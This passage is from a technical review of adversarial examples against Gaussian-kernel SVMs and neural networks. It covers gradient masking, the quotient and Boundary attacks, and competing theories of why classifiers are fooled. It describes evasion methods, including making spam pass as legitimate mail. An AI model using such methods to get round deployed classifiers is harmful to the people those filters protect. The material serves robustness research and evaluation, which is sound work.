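The gradient therefore vanishes far from all the data. It also vanishes at an isolated training point, where the point's own term is zero and the other training points are too far away to contribute. The bias b does not appear in the gradient, so it gives the attack no direction in either place.

Take again the positive training point at 1 and the negative one at −1, this time with equal weights and no bias. The boundary is then at 0 for every γ, exactly 1 away from an input at x = 1. DeepFool, and any other attack that treats the score as locally linear, estimates that distance as |f|/|f′|, which works out at (e^(4γ) − 1)/(4γ):

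| γ | Score at x = 1 | Slope at x = 1 | Estimated distance | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 1.23 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.073 | 13.4 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.99999 | 0.00007 | about 13,600 | 1 |

At γ = 1, a step of the estimated length lands at −12.4. This flips the label, but with a change 13 times larger than necessary. At γ = 3, the step lands so far out that both similarities round to zero and the score has no sign.

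An attack that moves by a fixed multiple of the gradient has the opposite problem. At γ = 10, with a multiplier of 0.1, the first step from x = 1 has length 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁷. Adding a step this small to 1 in double precision leaves x unchanged, so the attack never moves.

Rescaling the gradient solves the problem when the gradient is only too small. FGSM keeps only the signs of its components, and Biggio and colleagues scale every gradient to length one. But rescaling doesn't help when the gradient points the wrong way. If the input starts at 1.1 instead of 1 and γ = 1, the slope is negative, so the attack lowers the score by moving right, away from both training points. The score falls towards zero but never crosses it. Descent reaches the boundary from any positive starting point up to about 2.3 at γ = 0.1, but only up to 1.03 at γ = 1 and 1.00001 at γ = 3.

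High-dimensional inputs make the problem worse. When a test image is near one training image of its own class and many kernel widths from all the others, descent pushes it directly away from that one neighbour. If this direction is unrelated to the other class, it leads away from the boundary about half the time. The rest of the time, the attack does no better than random noise and travels roughly √d times the minimal distance to the boundary.

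### Han and Rubinstein's experiments

Han and Rubinstein demonstrated both failures on a toy dataset with two features. They trained one SVM with γ = 10² and another with γ = 10⁴, and both reached 100% test accuracy. Gradient descent moved two test points, at (−0.55, −0.1) and (−0.75, −0.5), to the first model's boundary. The same points either moved away from the second model's boundary or took far more steps to reach it. The second model's score was flat and close to zero over large areas.

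They also worked out when the gradient changes direction. With one support vector from each class, x₁ and x₂, both lying on the same side of the input x in feature k, the k-th component of the gradient is zero at

γ = [ln(α₁|x₁ᵏ − xᵏ|) − ln(α₂|x₂ᵏ − xᵏ|)] / (‖x − x₁‖² − ‖x − x₂‖²).

The superscript k denotes one feature. For the input at 1.1 in the example above, this is ln(0.1/2.1)/(0.01 − 4.41) ≈ 0.69. Descent moves towards the boundary below this value and away from the boundary above it. No such value exists when the two support vectors lie on opposite sides of the input, because moving away from one means moving towards the other.

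The main experiments used pairs of digits from MNIST, pairs from USPS (16 × 16 images of digits from envelopes) and the Spambase collection of 4,601 emails. The attack took 30 steps, and each step moved the most affected pixel by 5 to 10 grey levels times the square root of the step number. This rule rescales the gradient, so a small gradient alone cannot explain the failures.

Success rates fell steeply as the kernel narrowed, while test accuracy hardly changed:

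| Change of label | γ | Attack success | Test accuracy | Larger γ | Attack success | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 to 2 | 0.05 | 100% | 99.5% | 0.125 | 36.3% | 99.5% |
| MNIST, 4 to 3 | 0.05 | 82.5% | 99.5% | 0.125 | 11.8% | 99.5% |
| MNIST, 7 to 5 | 0.05 | 91.1% | 99.6% | 0.1 | 15.5% | 99.1% |
| USPS, 1 to 0 | 0.01 | 100% | 99.5% | 0.06 | 8.0% | 99.4% |
| USPS, 2 to 3 | 0.01 | 100% | 97.5% | 0.06 | 36.3% | 97.8% |
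| USPS, 6 to 7 | 0.01 | 92.9% | 99.7% | 0.06 | 8.2% | 99.7% |
| Spambase, legitimate to spam | 20 | 39.9% | 92.6% | 100 | 9.9% | 91.4% |
| Spambase, spam to legitimate | 20 | 34.6% | 92.6% | 100 | 13.3% | 91.4% |

Han and Rubinstein call this drop in attack success a phase transition. On the digits, most of the drop happens as γ increases two- to sixfold. The drop is more gradual on Spambase, where attempts to make legitimate mail look like spam succeeded 61.7% of the time at γ = 0.2 and still 48.6% of the time at γ = 10. The threshold also depends on the direction of the attack. At γ = 0.05, every attempt to turn a 1 into a 2 succeeded, but only 17% of attempts to turn a 2 into a 1 did.

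Gradient descent succeeded every time against linear SVMs trained on the same MNIST pairs. Attacks still succeeded less often against narrow kernels when the size of the change was explicitly limited. With the total change to an MNIST image capped at 39.2 (an average of 0.05 per pixel) and the change to any one pixel at 0.3, the success rate for attacks from 1 to 2 fell from 92.7% at γ = 0.05 to 30.4% at γ = 0.1.

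With all ten MNIST digits, the narrower kernel looked better on both accuracy and robustness. Two SVMs with γ = 0.05 had accuracies of about 87%, and the attack succeeded against them 92% of the time. With γ = 0.5, accuracy was 94.8%, and the attack succeeded only 24% of the time.

### Predicting failure from the support vectors

Han and Rubinstein also looked for a way to predict an attack's success without running it. They measured the distance from each support vector of one class to the nearest support vector of the other, then counted how many of these distances were at most 2/√γ. Two points separated by exactly 2/√γ have a similarity of e⁻⁴, or about 0.018.

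For attacks from 1 to 2 the count tracks the success rate well:

| γ | Support vectors with an opponent within 2/√γ | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 68.4% | 90.1% |
| 0.125 | 35.0% | 36.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 1.5% |

In other cases, the count can be far from the success rate. For USPS attacks from 1 to 0 at γ = 0.06, the count was 98.3% and the success rate was 8.0%. For MNIST attacks from 5 to 7 at γ = 0.1, the count was 0.2% and the success rate was 41.8%. Within each task, both figures generally fall as γ rises, but the count can't be read as a success rate.

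A low count is better evidence that the other class pulls too weakly on the gradient than that it is far away. Han and Rubinstein conclude that models are more secure when their opposing support vectors are further apart. A wide gap between classes does leave room for a distant boundary, but 2/√γ shrinks as γ rises, so the count can fall without any support vector moving. In the example with training points at 1 and −1, which are 2 apart, the count drops from 100% to zero as γ passes 1, while the boundary stays where it was.

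### The gradient-quotient attack

The same paper contains the best evidence that much of this apparent robustness was an artefact of the attack. A multiclass classifier gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest. Plain gradient descent lowers the current class's score, f₁, but it may also lower the runner-up's score, f₂, in which case f₂ never overtakes f₁. Han and Rubinstein instead descend the quotient f₁/f₂.

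On MNIST with γ = 0.5, this raised the success rate from about 24% to 100%. They tried values of γ from 0.01 to 10 and it succeeded every time. The changes were small, too:

| Ten-class MNIST model | Clean accuracy | Success of plain descent | Success of quotient attack | Average ℓ1 change, quotient attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBF SVM, γ = 0.5 | 95% | 24% | 100% | 17.4 to 18.1 |
| Linear SVM, C = 1,000 | 89% | 100% | 100% | 19.3 to 20.9 |

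On average, slightly smaller changes fooled the narrow-kernel SVMs than the linear ones. These averages are only upper bounds on the minimal perturbations, and plain descent fooled a linear SVM with C = 20,000 using changes of 18.1 to 18.7, so the models were probably about equally easy to fool. The difference between 24% and 100% came from the attack.

A short calculation explains why the quotient works so well. When both scores are positive,

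∇(f₁/f₂) = (f₁/f₂)(∇ln f₁ − ∇ln f₂),

so the attack follows the difference between the logarithms of the scores. Suppose each score is a single Gaussian bump, centred at c₁ and c₂. The logarithm of a bump is −γ‖x − c‖², and its gradient, −2γ(x − c), does not fade with distance. The difference between the two gradients is 2γ(c₁ − c₂), which is the same at every input. Descent therefore moves straight from the first centre towards the second, just as it would against a linear classifier. With centres at 1 and −1 the log-quotient is 4γx, and dividing it by its slope at x = 1 gives a distance of exactly 1 for every γ. The labels are the same as before, and the useless gradient has become a perfect one.

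Real class scores are sums of many positive and negative bumps plus a bias, so the direction is only approximately right. It can fail badly when f₂ is negative, because f₁ may then rise as the quotient falls. This happened on USPS at γ = 0.5, although the quotient attack still succeeded 71.2% of the time, against 38.2% for plain descent. On an RBF network, the quotient attack did slightly worse than plain descent, at 74.1% against 79.9%. A negative score also made it hard to turn other digits into a 0. Turning them into a 6 first doubled the success rate, which suggests that many of the direct attacks had failed because they lacked a route.

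The quotient is useless for a two-class SVM because the second score is −f, so the quotient is −1 everywhere and has no slope. The two-class success rates therefore remain untested by the stronger attack.

This obstacle comes from the formula for the score, though, and an attacker who knows the support vectors could avoid it. The score is f = P − N + b, where P is the sum of the terms from positive support vectors and N is the sum of those from negative ones. If b is zero or positive, the label is positive when P + b exceeds N, and the attacker can descend ln(P + b) − ln N. If b is negative, the attacker adds |b| to N instead. The −ln N term pulls the input towards a weighted average of the negative support vectors, dominated by the nearest, and this pull does not vanish as the kernel narrows.

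### Gradient masking and its warning signs

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference, each said to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on gradient masking, and new attacks defeated six of those completely and the seventh partially.

Most of the defences Athalye and colleagues studied broke the gradient through randomness, operations with no derivative or very long chains of computation. A Gaussian-kernel SVM has none of these, and its score is smooth and its gradient exact. But they also count a gradient as broken when every operation is differentiable and following the gradient still fails to reach the highest loss, which describes the input at 1.1 quite well.

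They list five warning signs:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- An attack without access to gradients does better than one that uses them.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change falls short of 100% success.
- Random sampling within the budget finds errors that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) adds a test of whether an attack has finished. If it has, doubling the number of steps should not increase its success. Han and Rubinstein's attack appears to fail this test by their own account. They stopped at 30 steps because more steps would have succeeded but would also have changed the images too visibly. That concern is reasonable, but a budget in a stated norm addresses it directly, and the attacker should be free to take as many steps as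 needed within that budget. Even in their runs with explicit budgets, they used only plain gradient descent.

Han and Rubinstein claim robustness only "to the attack" and say explicitly that they are not suggesting that a larger γ induces robustness in general. Yadav and colleagues omit this qualification when they summarise the result as a substantial increase in robustness.

The third warning sign is easy to check, because an attacker with no limit can always replace the input with an example of another class. Carlini and colleagues note that the median ℓ2 distance from an MNIST digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9, so no classifier that labels those images correctly can have a median minimal perturbation above 9. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers for marked ballots, applies this check to a neural network. Even when one iterative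 attack could change any pixel to any value, the measured robust accuracy was 16%, although the true figure had to be 0%. The researchers concluded that the gradients were masked, and they refined their attack.

Passing all five tests doesn't rule out gradient masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object to treating the tests as conclusive, since some masked models show none of the signs. They were concerned with defences that add random noise, but a model with a narrow kernel can also pass them despite masking. For example, random sampling will almost never find an enclosed class that occupies small balls in 784 dimensions. Random sampling and a gradient attack can therefore both fail when a small, well-aimed change would succeed.

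### Checks that suit a narrow kernel

Attacks that don't use gradients are the usual remedy. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) describes them as unaffected by masking, but for narrow kernels this is true of only some of them. Many estimate the slope by comparing scores at pairs of nearby inputs. If the true slope is almost zero, the estimate is too, and if the true slope points away from the boundary, so does an accurate estimate. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) make the same point in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* about neural networks whose scores form plateaus around the training samples. SPSA, which Yadav and colleagues use to check kernel machines for masking, also estimates the slope this way. It can expose gradients that are erratic at very small scales, but it is a weak test when the score is flat.

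Brendel and colleagues' own Boundary Attack needs only the label. It starts from an input that the classifier already assigns to another class, however far away, and works back towards the original:

1. Take a small random step that keeps the distance to the original the same.
2. If the label is still wrong, move slightly closer to the original.
3. Keep the new position if the label is still wrong there, and otherwise try again.

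The attack adjusts its step sizes to keep the wrong label on about half of its sideways steps. On a neural network for MNIST, its median change was 1.7 in ℓ2 (converted from the paper's per-pixel figures), compared with 1.3 for the best gradient attack and 5.7 for FGSM. It is therefore somewhat less precise than the best gradient attack on a model with good gradients, but it can still make progress where the score is flat.

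Brendel and colleagues start untargeted attacks from random noise, which a narrow-kernel SVM with a nonzero bias will assign to the default class. That works if the original belongs to the enclosed class. If the original is in the default class, noise will almost never get a different label, so the attack can't begin. It should then start from a training example of the enclosed class. That class may occupy many separate regions, and the attack tends to stay in the one where it began, so it makes sense to try several of the examples nearest the original.

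A search along the straight line between the input at 1.1 and the opposing training point at −1 locates the boundary to within about 0.002 by halving the interval ten times and checking the label each time. With many features, the straight line will rarely give the smallest change that flips the label, but it always gives an upper bound on that change, whatever the kernel width.

Biggio and colleagues noticed that gradient descent can end in a flat region far from all the data, where the input may or may not have crossed the boundary. They kept gradient descent but added a term, which they call mimicry, that rewards similarity to known legitimate examples. In their test on malicious PDF files, where the attacker could add up to 50 keywords, mimicry made evasion of an RBF SVM with γ = 1 significantly more likely. It hindered attacks on a linear SVM, because plain descent was already taking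 the most direct route.

An attacker can also use gradients from another model. Carlini and colleagues recommend computing the attack on an undefended model that is as similar as possible to the target, then trying the result on the target. For a narrow-kernel SVM, the obvious choice is an SVM with a wider kernel trained on the same data. Han and Rubinstein ran a similar test with the quotient attack, but they kept γ at 0.5 and varied the training images. Changes computed on one SVM fooled another SVM 65% to 72% of the time and an RBF network 61% to 69% of the time.

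Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to combine attacks input by input, counting an input as robust only if every attack fails on it. This matters for kernel classifiers because the best attack can differ between inputs to the same model. Plain gradient descent works well for moving an input out of an enclosed class, because the input should move away from the nearest training points. Moving an input into an enclosed class usually requires an attack that uses information about where that class lies.

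## The argument that linearity causes adversarial examples

Gradient attacks can stall on a narrow kernel, but a single gradient step can fool many ordinary neural networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks fail because they are too linear. Researchers had at first suspected the opposite, that deep networks were so nonlinear that tiny pockets of wrong labels lay near every input. The linearity argument is the main theoretical reason to expect local kernels to be robust.

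### From a linear score to a deep network

An 8-bit image discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a sensible classifier should give the same label to two images that differ by less than that in every pixel. A linear classifier may still give them different labels. If it has n features and weights of average magnitude m, an attacker who moves every feature by ε, up or down to match the sign of its weight, shifts the score by εmn. This shift grows in proportion to n, even though each feature changes by only ε.

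With weights of magnitude 1 and ε = 1/255, the score shifts by 3.1 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit and by 590 for a colour image with 150,528 values. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by only 0.1 and 1.5, respectively.

The next premise is that modern networks are nearly linear by design. A rectified linear unit outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. Both are linear over wide ranges of input, which makes them easier to train. Sigmoid units level off at either end, but practitioners tune them to stay in the middle, where they are close to linear too.

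Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that a change calculated as if the whole network were linear should fool it, and FGSM calculates such a change. The conclusion doesn't strictly follow from the premises and needed testing, since a stack of nearly linear layers can still be quite nonlinear between an image and its altered version.

### What one gradient step achieves

Goodfellow and colleagues ran FGSM on several models, including softmax regression, which gives each class a linear score and predicts the class with the highest score. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

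| Model | Data | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, rescaled | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

A logistic regression model that separated 3s from 7s with 1.6% error misclassified 99% of FGSM examples at ε = 0.25. FGSM finds the exact worst-case perturbation for that model, so the higher error rate only confirms that ε was large enough. The maxout results are more informative because a single step isn't guaranteed to work on a deep network.

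The allowed perturbation was large, though. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.25 moves an image by 7 in ℓ2, and Carlini and colleagues report a median distance of less than 9 between an MNIST digit and the most similar image with a different label. Goodfellow and colleagues defend this size by arguing that MNIST pixels are essentially either ink or no ink, and that people can still read the altered digits.

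They also varied ε for a single image and plotted the network's class scores. The scores changed in visibly straight segments, and the wrong labels held over a wide range of ε. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks still misclassified 91.1% of examples when the attack targeted the whole ensemble, so the errors were not specific to individual networks.

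A network with near-linear units can still be defended. When Goodfellow and colleagues added FGSM examples to a maxout network's training, its error under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size barely helped, leaving the error at 86.2%. They argue that a network with a hidden layer can in principle keep its output constant around each training point and still give different points different labels, which a linear classifier cannot do.

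### Why models agree on the wrong class

Changes computed to make one network misclassify an input often work on another network, and the two networks often assign the same wrong class. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained on the same task all resemble the linear classifier fitted to the same data. That classifier's weights hardly depend on which training examples are used, so the networks make the same mistakes.

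To test this, they attacked a deep maxout network and gave the altered digits to softmax regression and to a shallow RBF network. Among the digits that fooled the maxout network, softmax regression chose the same wrong class 54.6% of the time and the RBF network 16.0% of the time. Much of this gap exists because the RBF network made fewer mistakes. Among the digits that each model also misclassified, softmax regression agreed with the maxout network 84.6% of the time and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time.

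If errors fell evenly across the nine wrong digits, two models would agree 11% of the time by chance. Some digits look alike, so a fair baseline would be higher, but probably not as high as 84.6%. The RBF network's lower agreement fits the hypothesis. But it also matched softmax regression's class 53.6% of the time, and Goodfellow and colleagues concluded from this that the RBF network's behaviour has a strong linear component. They accept that linearity doesn't explain every shared mistake.

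### More pixels do not bring the boundary closer

Adding features to the input does not necessarily make a classifier easier to fool, although the formula εmn seems to imply that it does. Suppose that each of n pixels averages 0.05 in one class and −0.05 in the other, with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5, and that the classes are equally common. One pixel alone identifies the class 54% of the time. The sum of all the pixels averages ±0.05n, with noise of standard deviation 0.5√n, so the sign of the sum is correct with probability Φ(0.1√n), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 84% for 100 pixels and 99.7% for 784.

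Every weight in the sum is 1, so the ℓ∞ minimal perturbation is the absolute value of the sum divided by n. For a typical input this is 0.05 at either image size. A larger n lets the attacker shift the score further, but it also increases the score the attacker has to overcome.

| Budget ε per pixel | Robust accuracy, 100 pixels | Robust accuracy, 784 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 99.7% |
| 0.025 | 69.1% | 91.9% |
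| 0.05 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.075 | 30.9% | 8.1% |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 0.3% |

Inputs with more pixels cluster more tightly around a distance of 0.05, so larger images are safer below 0.05 and less safe above it.

The original intuition is still partly right, because extra pixels allow a classifier to be accurate using much weaker signals. To reach 99.7% accuracy with 100 pixels, the class averages would have to be ±0.14. With 150,528 values, ±0.0036 would be enough, which is less than one grey level on a scale from 0 to 1. High dimension therefore allows a very accurate classifier to be very fragile, but doesn't guarantee that it will be.

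Replacing the linear classifier would not help here. An attacker with a budget of 0.05 can shift every pixel by that amount towards the other class. The two classes then have identical distributions, so no classifier can exceed 50% accuracy. The same reasoning shows that no classifier can do better than the sum at any smaller budget. The most accurate boundary is flat, and a Gaussian-kernel classifier with one centre at each class average, equal weights and no bias has this same boundary at every width. A well-trained RBF classifier would come close to this boundary wherever the data lie, so it would have the same weakness.

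Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, had already objected that as the number of pixels rises, the classifier's score grows along with the shift an attacker can cause in it. They enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, added slight noise to both versions and trained a linear SVM on each. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. The ℓ2 change needed to fool the classifier on 99% of the test digits rose from 4.6 to 31, but the average change per pixel was nearly the same, at 0.16 for the small images and 0.155 for the large ones.

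They also built a task on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of each 100 × 100 image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class learned to ignore the left half and weight the pixels in the right half equally. To reach its decision boundary, an attacker has to turn the right half grey, and a person would then be undecided too. Although the classifier is linear and has 10,000 inputs, small changes don't fool it, because each pixel on the right differs strongly between the classes.

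### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin offer a different explanation, based on the fact that real data vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Suppose that one class lies at x₁ = 1 and the other at x₁ = −1, while x₂ stays within 0.05 of zero for every example. A linear classifier with score x₁ has its boundary at a distance of 1 from each class. The score x₁ + 10x₂ gives every example the same label, but its boundary passes about 0.1 from a typical example. An attacker can cross that boundary by changing mainly x₂, which hardly varies among genuine examples.

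The tilt is the angle between the classifier's weight vector and the line joining the class averages. In this example it is about 84°. For normally distributed data whose variance in one direction is a millionth of that in the other, tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the labels. By the same geometry, the typical distance to the boundary falls to about a sixth of what it was.

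A flat boundary can therefore be robust or fragile, and the difference may not show up in clean accuracy. On the 3s and 7s, Tanay and Griffin found that the tilt rose with the SVM's penalty C, from about 4° at C = 0.00001 to 83° at C = 10. Test error was lowest at C = 0.01. From C = 0.1 upwards, training error approached zero and test error rose, so the extra tilt was overfitting. The changes that fooled these overfitted classifiers looked like faint random noise, much like those that fool deep networks. With a smaller C, the changes were visible and resembled the difference between an average 3 and an average 7.

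In the black-and-white task, they replaced 5% of the images with pure noise. The boundary of a soft-margin SVM tilted by about 3°, while that of a hard-margin SVM, which must classify every training image correctly, tilted by 87°. The hard-margin SVM maximised the distance from the boundary to the nearest training image, which left the average image very close to the boundary.

When the kernel is wide, raising γ with C fixed could increase the tilt of an RBF SVM too, because it is equivalent to raising the penalty of a linear SVM. Vulnerability also depends on how the features are scaled. When Tanay and Griffin rescaled the MNIST data to have equal variance in every direction, the best linear SVM had only 1.5% test error, but changes of around 10⁻¹⁸ in the original pixels were enough to make it misclassify images. A Gaussian kernel computed on the rescaled data would likewise treat these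 tiny changes as large distances.

Tanay and Griffin suggest that deep networks have a nonlinear form of overfitted tilt, but they didn't test this, and they concede that nobody knew how to regularise deep networks effectively. Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, conjecture that adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked examples, works by removing the tilt along low-variance directions.

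### Counting the linear pieces

A network of rectified linear units is made up of many pieces, each exactly linear. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) developed a method to find every point where a straight line through the input space passes from one piece to the next. They applied it to the line between an image and its FGSM version. If the network were linear along that line, the line would stay within a single piece.

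Sotoudeh and Thakur found that the line from an image to its adversarial example crossed many linear regions. It also crossed more than a line of the same length in a random direction did, by a median factor of 1.36 for ordinary networks on one of their two image datasets. For about a quarter of those images, however, the two lines crossed roughly the same number or the random line crossed more. They concluded that adversarial examples lie in unusually nonlinear directions and that the hypothesis's core assumption is false.

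They acknowledge that the hypothesis doesn't require strict linearity, because a line can cross many pieces with almost the same slope. They therefore compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line and found an average difference of over 250%. This is strong evidence against treating the network as one flat surface, but FGSM can succeed without one. If the gradient changes from (1, 1) to (3.5, −1.5), it has changed by 250%, but a step in the direction (1, 1) still changes the score at the same rate. The attack depends on the slope in the direction of the step, which a comparison of whole gradients doesn't isolate.

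A bigger problem for the linearity hypothesis is their finding that networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer linear pieces along these lines than ordinary networks, so the more robust networks were also more linear. This is possible because a linear function is robust if its slope is small relative to its score. Making a classifier less linear is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for robustness.

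### Predictive but fragile features

In the example with weak pixels, the classifier is fragile because the most useful information is easy to alter. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that this happens in real image classifiers. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of ±1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each input. They call a feature non-robust if it is useful but not robustly useful.

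Each weak pixel has a usefulness of about 0.1. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 can change this to −0.1, making the pixel point to the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using such features because it does not measure how easily someone could change them.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by training networks on images that look mislabelled. For each training image, they chose another class and used PGD to alter the image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to that class. They then gave the altered image the new label, so a person might see a cat labelled "deer". They trained new networks on these images alone and tested them on unaltered images with correct labels. One of the datasets, Restricted ImageNet, groups photographs into nine broad classes.

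| Training data | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class and relabelled | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards a fixed wrong class and relabelled | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The bottom row is the most persuasive because all the images of one class there receive the same wrong label, so a network that learned from their visible content would get nearly every test image wrong. Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The small changes must therefore have carried real information about the new class. This counts against overfitted tilt as a full explanation, because changes that reflected only accidents of the training set would not help classify new images.

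In a related experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered the training images to keep mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on these images gave 48% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, compared with 4% for ordinary training on the originals. But the benefit faded at larger budgets. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) and measured 2.0% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They found that the altered images still contained non-robust features.

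According to the fragile-features account, another reason different models make the same mistakes is that they learn the same fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images and found that the designs that learned most from these images were also most easily fooled by changes computed on the original network.

A tilted boundary can be the most accurate one when some features are fragile. Suppose that one feature averages ±1 with standard deviation 1, and another averages ±0.1 with standard deviation 0.1. They are equally informative, but the second is ten times easier to change. The most accurate classifier uses the score x₁ + 10x₂, the same tilted score as before. It is correct 92% of the time, and a typical point lies 0.2 from its boundary. A boundary perpendicular to the line between the class averages is correct only 84% of the time, but a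 typical point lies 1 from it. The tilt here comes from the data and not from overfitting, and Tanay and Griffin also recognise that this can happen.

This is a special case of a result that Ilyas and colleagues analyse. For two Gaussian classes with means ±μ and the same covariance matrix Σ, the most accurate classifier predicts the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. This rule is linear, and the factor Σ⁻¹ gives extra weight to directions with little variance.

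The linearity and fragile-features explanations are compatible. The term εmn describes how small changes to the input add up, and the fragile-features account explains why the classifier has weights that an attacker can exploit. But the two explanations predict different results from switching to RBF units. If linearity were the cause, the switch should help. If the cause is fragile features, an RBF classifier that learns to use them will also be vulnerable, and one that can't use them may lose accuracy.

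### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Ilyas and colleagues never claimed that fragile features explain every adversarial example. They cite a response to their paper in which Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not exploit such features. A new network could not learn to classify ordinary images well from these examples. Later, *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argued that many fragile features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers, rather than to meaningless patterns in the dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questioned whether these features are truly useful, reasoning that if they are, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

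Crawford and colleagues describe the fragile-features theory as widely accepted but incomplete. To see which examples it covers, they attacked one network and gave the altered images to four others that differed only in their random starting weights. If the others' outputs changed too, the attack had probably used features of the data. If not, it had found an "adversarial bug", their term for a blind spot of the attacked network. On ordinary networks, attacks with small budgets produced many bugs, while those with larger budgets mostly used features.

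The bugs were also fragile. When Crawford and colleagues applied small crops, flips, rotations and colour shifts to examples designed not to fool the other networks, about 86% returned to their original label, whereas ordinary PGD examples kept the wrong label 95% of the time.

Gorton and Lewis (2025) write in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that there is still no consensus on the underlying cause of adversarial examples. They suggest that superposition may be the main cause. Superposition means that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap and a change aimed at one concept disturbs others. In toy models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and changing robustness also changed the amount of superposition. In a full-sized image network, they showed only that adversarial training changes superposition.

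Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, found that superposition was enough to cause vulnerability in synthetic tasks, and that the input changes PGD made matched those they predicted from the overlaps between features. They present this explanation as a complement to older ones. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects superposition to non-robust features. It reports that adversarially trained models drop these features, and proposes that they do so partly because these features interfere most with others.

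*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) still lists local linearity among the proposed explanations but calls the origins of adversarial examples mysterious. Its own explanation is based on the dimension of the region of input space that a network confidently assigns to each class. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, this region has about 3,060 dimensions out of a possible 3,072, whereas real images of a class span roughly 10 to 20. A region with so many dimensions lies close to almost every image. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions tended to be more robust.

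Salvatore and colleagues studied neural networks, but their reasoning also applies to an RBF classifier with a very narrow kernel and a nonzero bias. Such a classifier assigns nearly the whole space to a default class, so every input of the enclosed class lies close to the default class's region.

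## The claim that RBF units resist adversarial examples

If linearity makes networks easy to fool, units that respond only near a fixed point should make them harder to fool. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on MNIST with a small RBF network. In their closing summary, they state without qualification that RBF networks are resistant to adversarial examples, but in the body of the paper they claim only that these networks are immune "in the sense that they have low confidence when they are fooled".

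Each unit in such a network gives the probability that its class is present:

p(y = 1 | x) = exp(−(x − μ)ᵀβ(x − μ)),

where μ is a learned centre and the matrix β sets how fast the output falls in each direction. (The paper prints the formula without the minus sign, which works only if β is negative.) When β is γ times the identity matrix, the output is the Gaussian kernel between x and μ. A kernel SVM has a centre at every support vector, but this network had no hidden layers, so it presumably had just one unit per digit.

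Under FGSM at ε = 0.25, the RBF network mislabelled 55.4% of the test digits. Its average confidence was 1.2% on these mistakes, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. Under the same attack, the maxout network mislabelled more digits, and its confidence on the mistakes was close to 100%.

For a Gaussian unit, an output of 60.6% corresponds to a distance of about σ from the centre, and 1.2% to about 3σ. Very roughly, the attack moved the digits it caused to be misclassified from one kernel width to three away from the nearest centre.

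Goodfellow and colleagues do not report the RBF network's error on clean digits, so we cannot tell how much of the 55.4% error the attack caused. They call the model low in capacity and say nobody can expect it to be right everywhere.

### Recall against precision

Goodfellow and colleagues compare linear and RBF units by recall and precision, two terms from information retrieval. A unit's recall is the share of its class that it responds to, and its precision is the share of its responses that are correct. A linear unit for the digit 3 responds to any image that lies far enough in the direction of its weights. It therefore responds to most 3s, but also, often very strongly, to images that look nothing like a 3. An RBF unit responds only near its centre, so its responses are usually correct but it misses many 3s.

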